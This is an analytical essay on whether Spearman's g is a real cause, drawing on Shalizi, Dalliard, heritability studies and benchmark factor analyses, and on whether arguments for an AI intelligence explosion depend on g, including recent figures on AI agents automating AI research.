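The most dramatic example in Shalizi's post is also the least reliable. Rick Heber gave special training to children whose mothers had IQs below 70. Four years after the training ended, the children reportedly averaged 127, compared with 90 for a control group. Shalizi took this from a summary in a 1973 book by the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky. The 37-point gap is more than twice what the randomised trials found, and the case that IQ is malleable is stronger without this example.

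### A heritable score without a single cause

In *g, a Statistical Myth*, Shalizi argues that g could be substantially heritable without being real. His example is an invented trait, the sum of a person's height and the level of triglycerides (a type of fat) in their blood. Both are heritable, so their sum is too, even though it is meaningless. Wainschtein and colleagues estimate heritability at 0.71 for height and 0.29 for triglycerides. If the two are unrelated and vary equally, the heritability of their sum is about 0.50, higher than the same team's estimate for fluid intelligence.

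In Thomson's sampling model, each test score is a sum of many independent abilities plus a little noise, and so is the g that factor analysis extracts from the scores. If each ability has a heritability of 0.5, the scores and g will both have a heritability of just under 0.5. Heritability alone therefore cannot show that g is a cause.

But Shalizi's comparison of g to height plus triglycerides leaves out a difference in genetic correlation, which measures how much two traits share the same genetic influences. Shalizi assumed for simplicity that the genetic correlation between height and triglycerides was zero. The best evidence in Dalliard's reply, *Is Psychometric g a Myth?*, is a quotation from a 2004 review by Robert Plomin and Frank Spinath, who put the genetic correlations between different mental abilities close to 1.

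A genetic correlation close to 1 between different tests counts against the simplest sampling model. If every ability has its own genes and all are equally heritable, two tests that correlate at 0.5 should also have a genetic correlation of about 0.5. For the genetic correlation to be close to 1, the same genes would have to affect many abilities. That is quite possible, since a gene that affects how nerve cells grow could do so throughout the brain.

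Genes with such broad effects need not act through one property called g. According to *The distance between genotype and human intelligence is long*, intelligence is associated with thousands of variants, each of which typically accounts for 0.01 to 0.02 percent of the variance. Each variant might influence many abilities by a different route. Researchers can test whether a variant works only through g, because it should then affect every test in proportion to the test's loading on g. Extracting a general factor from the genetic correlations would not show this, because any table of positive correlations produces one.

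The genetic correlations may also be too high. If people with good memories tend to have children with people who have large vocabularies, the children inherit both sets of variants together, and memory and vocabulary look genetically linked even if no variant affects both. Tan and colleagues found evidence that choice of partner had inflated the apparent genetic overlap between 22 pairs of traits. Those traits were mostly medical, psychiatric and social, so the finding does not show how large the error is for mental abilities. Shalizi also points to genetic disorders such as Williams syndrome, which impair some abilities much more than others. These disorders show that genes can affect particular abilities without lowering all abilities together, though someone who believes in both g and specific abilities can accept that.

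### Evidence beyond factor analysis

Defenders of g had gone beyond factor analysis well before Shalizi wrote. Dalliard points out that Jensen's 1998 book, which runs to nearly 700 pages, is mostly about other kinds of evidence. Whether that evidence supports g as a cause is a separate question.

Jensen and J. Philippe Rushton reported that the tests with the highest g loadings are also the most heritable. Dalliard cites a meta-analysis that put the true correlation between the two at 1.0, and concludes that g loadings are a pure index of genetic influence. But the sampling model can produce the same pattern. Suppose the abilities in the shared pool have a heritability of 0.6, and those that only one test uses have a heritability of 0.2. In Shalizi's simulation, 94 percent of the abilities behind test 1 came from the pool, so its heritability would be about 0.58. For test 5 the share was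 33 percent, which gives a heritability of about 0.33. Test 1 had a g loading of 0.955 and test 5 had one of 0.416, so the more heavily loaded test is more heritable, although the model has no single common cause. A theory with g as a cause needs a similar assumption, that g is more heritable than the specific abilities. Measurement error adds to the pattern, because a noisy test has a lower loading and a lower heritability.

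Training studies have the same weakness. Dalliard cites a meta-analysis in which people who retook IQ tests improved most on the tests with the lowest g loadings, and another in which working-memory training improved the trained skills for a while but no others. He concludes that specific abilities can be trained but g generally can't. But the sampling model also predicts that the least g-loaded tests will gain most, if practice mainly improves the abilities that only one test uses. And if abilities are separate, training one shouldn't improve the others. Weak transfer is a problem for theories in which abilities strongly help one another, but not for Shalizi's argument.

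Gains from schooling pose a problem for both sides. A school teaches many skills at once, so it could raise a total score without changing any common cause. But if g is a cause and schooling raises it, then g can be trained. Jensen called gains from practice hollow, meaning that people got better at the tests without becoming more capable in general. The long rise in IQ scores raises a similar question, because it was much larger on some parts of the tests than on others. A rise in g alone should have raised scores on each part in proportion to its g loading.

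The evidence that g predicts success is strong. Ian Deary and colleagues measured g in British children at age 11 and compared it with their school exam results about five years later. g explained about 59 percent of the variance in mathematics results, a correlation of 0.77, and 18 percent in art and design. After they controlled for g, verbal ability explained only another 2.2 percent on average. In US Air Force studies, g was the best predictor of performance in training and on the job in every specialty, and tests tailored to each specialty added little.

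These results show that g is a very useful summary, but not that it is a cause. Mathematics and most jobs draw on many abilities, so a total of many abilities should predict performance in them well. Shalizi imagines a score that combines IQ with physical fitness and good looks. It would probably predict success in life better than IQ does, but nobody would suppose that one hidden quality produced all three. In *The Fundamental Intuition* (Cato Unbound, 2007), Turkheimer compares g to longitude. Longitude is very useful for finding places, but he thinks looking for g in the brain or the genome is as misguided as searching the seabed for the Greenwich Meridian.

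Dalliard reports small to moderate correlations between g and brain size, the volumes of grey and white matter, and the speed at which nerves conduct signals. A correlation of 0.3, for example, would account for 9 percent of the variance in g. Brain size could correlate with g because a larger brain helps many separate abilities a little. Jensen's proposal that g is the overall speed or efficiency of the brain is more specific, and it could be right. To confirm it, researchers would need to change that one property and see whether scores on all kinds of tests changed in proportion to the tests' g loadings. Dalliard cites no such experiment and accepts that there is no well-validated model of g in the brain.

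## Do arguments about an intelligence explosion depend on g?

In an intelligence explosion, machines would improve the design of their successors, and machine ability would rise rapidly. Most of the argument does not rely on g, though the name suggests it does. The argument requires machines that are good at AI research, and they could be good at it whether or not a single ability causes the correlations among people's test scores. Doubts about g matter more for the claim that these machines would also become good at everything else, and for attempts to put people and machines on one scale of intelligence.

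### The argument in steps

The statistician I. J. Good set out the idea in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses every person at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and people would fall far behind. This argument doesn't depend on g, because Good included skill at design in his definition rather than predicting it from a high score on something else. But the argument doesn't show that anyone can build such a machine.

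In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) turned this into a chain of premises: people will build a machine as intelligent as an average person, soon afterwards there will be a machine more intelligent than any person, and then there will be one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The last premise relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

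One can also state the argument in terms of particular abilities:

1. Machines become as good at AI research as the people who do it.
2. They build successors that are better at AI research than they are.
3. This repeats, and the gains do not shrink too fast.
4. The gains spread to other abilities, such as doing science or designing weapons.

The first three steps aren't about why some people do better than others. A machine could match human researchers and then improve itself even if there were no g among them.

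Shrinking returns are a more serious problem for these steps. Suppose that ability at AI research grows 1.5 times with each generation of machines. It is then 7.6 times as high after five generations and more than 100 times as high after twelve. But if the gain halves each time, from 50 percent to 25 to 12.5, ability is only 2.3 times as high after five generations and never reaches 2.4 times.

Chalmers thinks diminishing returns may be the most serious obstacle of this kind. He replies that even small differences in design ability seem to have large effects, since Alan Turing helped invent the computer and an average person would have produced nothing comparable. This is weak evidence about machines, because one inventor's success does not show how much a tenth generation of improvements would add. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the idea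 of an intelligence explosion relies on growth assumptions that lack enough support, and that Chalmers does not provide it. Showing that g is or is not a cause would not settle this dispute.

### Would other abilities improve too?

Chalmers foresaw an objection from people who deny that intelligence is a single thing. In a footnote, he cites Shalizi's essay as arguing that g is a statistical artifact. He then restates his argument without the word "intelligence". It needs one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and a second ability that people care about and that rises with the first. (He labels the first ability G, but it has nothing to do with Spearman's g.)

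Suppose the second ability in the example above is chemistry. If improvements in AI research don't transfer to it, then after five generations the machines are 7.6 times better at AI research and no better at chemistry. If they gain 80 percent as much in chemistry on a logarithmic scale, they become 7.6 to the power of 0.8, or about 5, times better at it. AI research takes off in both cases, but the consequences for the rest of the world are very different.

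We cannot tell from human test scores which case is more likely. Chalmers points out that abilities that go together in people need not go together in machines. Conversely, human abilities might be as separate as in Thomson's sampling model, while a single training process improves many abilities at once in machines.

Chalmers also gives two reasons why the fourth step requires less than it seems to. First, the abilities only have to rise together in some type of machine, and designers could choose to build that type. Second, a machine that is good at AI research does not have to be good at chemistry if it can build another machine that is. The second reason is a strong reply to anyone who hopes to refute the argument for an intelligence explosion with Shalizi's essay. But the chemistry machine may need the results of experiments that nobody has done, and better design cannot always make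 up for missing data.

### Scales that run past human beings

People sometimes describe a future machine as having an IQ of 1,000. An IQ is a person's rank within a human population, converted to a position on a bell curve centred on 100. On that curve, about one person in 76 billion would score 200 or more, and only about 8 billion people are alive. An IQ of 1,000 has no meaning, because there is no population in which anyone could hold that rank. The four steps don't depend on such a number, but nobody can work out what a machine could do by extending the IQ scale.

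Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI, argues instead that the gap in intelligence between a chimpanzee and a human is far greater than the gap between a village idiot and Einstein. This comparison does not depend on g, because whatever all people have and chimpanzees lack produces no differences between people, so it cannot show up in a factor analysis of human test scores.

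The comparison between species shows that a change in minds can have enormous effects, but not that the change was a move along a single scale. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, attributes the intellectual advances of the last 50,000 years to tools such as writing and mathematics, not to better brains. If so, much of the difference between people and chimpanzees comes from what people have learned from one another.

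Machines and people also find different things hard. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found a general factor in the results of 156 language models on 10 benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for testing AI). They then gave ten models from 2025 some tests that psychologists use on people. In one, the player searches boxes for hidden tokens and should avoid boxes that cannot contain one. Eleven people scored 0.90 on average from memory and 0.98 when they could see their earlier moves, so remembering was the hard part for them. The models could always see their earlier moves, yet several scored close to zero on the hard version with pictures. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when text accompanied the picture. Newer models may do better, but a general factor among models doesn't guarantee that one scale will fit both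 models and people.

In December 2025, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, argued about general competence, not g. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun said that general intelligence does not exist because human intelligence is highly specialised, and Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence.

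### Shalizi's own view

Shalizi's post on the Singularity, a popular name for the intelligence explosion, does not mention g or the 2007 essay. *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010) argues that the Singularity was the industrial revolution and was over by the end of 1918. Technology grew exponentially and unpredictably, and human life changed beyond recognition. Markets and bureaucracies became vast systems for processing information, with what he calls an "implacable drive" to expand, although they are not intelligent in the way people are. He introduces the argument as a "semi-crank pet notion", so it is hardly a considered forecast, and he gives no reason why machines could not improve their successors.

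In 2025 he returned to the theme in a *Science* article with Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans. They argued that large AI models are cultural and social technologies, more like print, markets and bureaucracies than like intelligent agents, because they give people access to what other people have already worked out. That may describe the models well, but the first three steps depend on whether a system can do AI research, and a cultural technology might be able to.

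So the link between the 2007 essay and the risks of AI comes mostly from readers. Chalmers, who made this link, took the essay as a reason to reword his argument, not to give it up.

### A general factor in AI benchmarks

Researchers now use the same methods on AI models that psychologists use on people. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analysed the benchmark results behind its index of AI capability, which combines 39 benchmarks into one score. The first principal component described about half the variance, and the weights Epoch lists for it are all positive.

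Benchmark scores mostly correlate positively, so by Shalizi's theorem a general component is close to inevitable. Epoch checked that this component was larger than any in random data, but random data has no built-in correlations. Shalizi's invented tables of positive correlations would pass the same check without any common cause. Epoch also had to fill in missing scores using those of similar models, which may have made the component look larger.

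Epoch describes two worlds that could produce these results, and the scores would look much the same in either. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at everything, so improving it raises every score. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each one because customers want them all.

A second, smaller component contrasts models that are good at acting as agents, for example by operating a computer, with models that are good at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models at the agent end were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five at the other end were all from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models did not become exceptional at mathematics as a side effect. Epoch takes this as weak evidence for the contingent world, which is fair, since the component was only borderline statistically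 significant.

Krakauer analysed how the general factor changed over time, using five benchmarks covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. Across the nineteen models with scores on all five, the first component accounted for 90 percent of the variance, far more than it does in people. But newer models are better at nearly everything, and when Krakauer removed the trend over time from each benchmark, the share fell to 77 percent.

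| Models | Benchmarks | Number of models | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All with complete scores | 5 | 19 | 90% |
| The same, with the time trend removed | 5 | 19 | 77% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 5 | 7 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 5 | 7 | 77% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 4 | 64% |

The evidence for the "fall" in Krakauer's title is much weaker than the evidence for the 77 percent figure for all models. The 64 percent figure comes from four models and four benchmarks, and Krakauer accepts that no significance test is possible with so few. The earlier drop from 92 to 77 percent compares two groups of only seven models. Krakauer attributes it to companies building different kinds of model, but it could also come from benchmarks becoming too easy. When the best models approach full marks on a benchmark, their scores bunch together and the correlations weaken, just as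 the narrow range of Guilford's students weakened his correlations.

Krakauer also subtracted the first component and found that what remained of the scores correlated negatively, at −0.24 on average. Krakauer interprets this as models gaining some abilities at the expense of others. But the subtraction produces most of this pattern. The five benchmarks had almost equal weights, so each model's five remainders must add up to about zero. If the remainders vary equally, their average correlation has to be about −0.25, with or without trade-offs. Shalizi's warning against mistaking the method's results for facts about minds applies here too.

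For language models, at least, size is an obvious candidate for what the general factor measures. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor in a large set of benchmark results appeared to be a stand-in for model size. A statistical model that accounted separately for size fitted the results better and no longer had that factor. Size could be a common cause of high scores without being an ability, much as good nutrition could raise children's scores on every test.

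### Changing models instead of comparing them

Correlations between language models' benchmark scores partly reflect how the industry builds the models. Unlike the people psychologists test, language models are designed, and they come from a small number of companies that learn from one another, train on much of the same text, and know which benchmarks their customers will look at. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and warns that a wide range of release dates inflates such figures, because a model from 2019 will do worse than one from 2025 on almost any test.

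Unlike psychologists, developers can train two copies of a model that differ in one respect and compare them on every benchmark. If extra training in programming also improved scores in chemistry and law, that would be transfer. If a single general ability caused all the correlations between benchmarks, the training should raise every score roughly in proportion to the benchmark's loading on the general factor. The same pattern in people would confirm that g is a cause.

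Adding computing power is a less informative experiment. A larger model can learn more about everything, so its scores should rise in every subject even if it learns each one separately. Training a model on one subject and testing it on the others would distinguish the two worlds.

Haznitrama and colleagues tried the simpler intervention of turning off some models' step-by-step reasoning. Scores rose consistently on abstract text puzzles with eight possible answers, but did not change consistently on puzzles in pictures or on those where the models had to write their own answer. An intervention can therefore affect even closely related tests differently. But this one changed how the models answered, not what they had learned, so it doesn't measure transfer from training.

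Companies also spend heavily on training material for particular industries. Epoch considers this stronger evidence for the contingent world than the Claude component, though companies might buy such material even if its benefits spread widely.

A contingent world would slow the fourth step but might not stop it. Epoch concludes that in such a world developers must pay for every improvement on every benchmark. Machines that did AI research cheaply would lower that cost. Progress would then be fastest in fields where a computer can generate and check the training material, and slowest in fields that require clinical trials.

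### Is AI research one ability?

The first step treats AI research as a single skill, but the research includes many kinds of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimated how often AI agents complete the company's own research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports estimates of 79 percent for monitoring training runs for problems and 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users. The second task may be harder for people too, but an overall success rate would still hide a large difference within one profession.

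This kind of unevenness limits the speed of the whole process. Suppose agents can do half of a project ten times faster but cannot speed up the other half. The project then takes 55 percent as long, so it goes only about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the agents did their half instantly, it would go only twice as fast. An explosion therefore requires machines to handle nearly all of AI research, including the parts they are worst at.

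The agents' success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13 to 35 percent. Researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate, so the models' own improvement could be smaller than this. In an earlier report in September, OpenAI said that research has many potential bottlenecks and that overall progress would probably not keep pace with its figures on agent use.

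An outside estimate suggests the effect is already substantial. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the evaluation organisation METR measured Anthropic's progress on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times its historical rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged that help from AI probably explained most of the acceleration, although it had no controlled experiment. The gain may not extend to research with less clear goals.

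Judgement about what to try next is one of the harder parts of AI research to automate. OpenAI's researchers still criticised the agents for lacking it. When asked about ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra, they credited those ideas to people. But they said the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights about how to train the later GPT-6.2 Astra.
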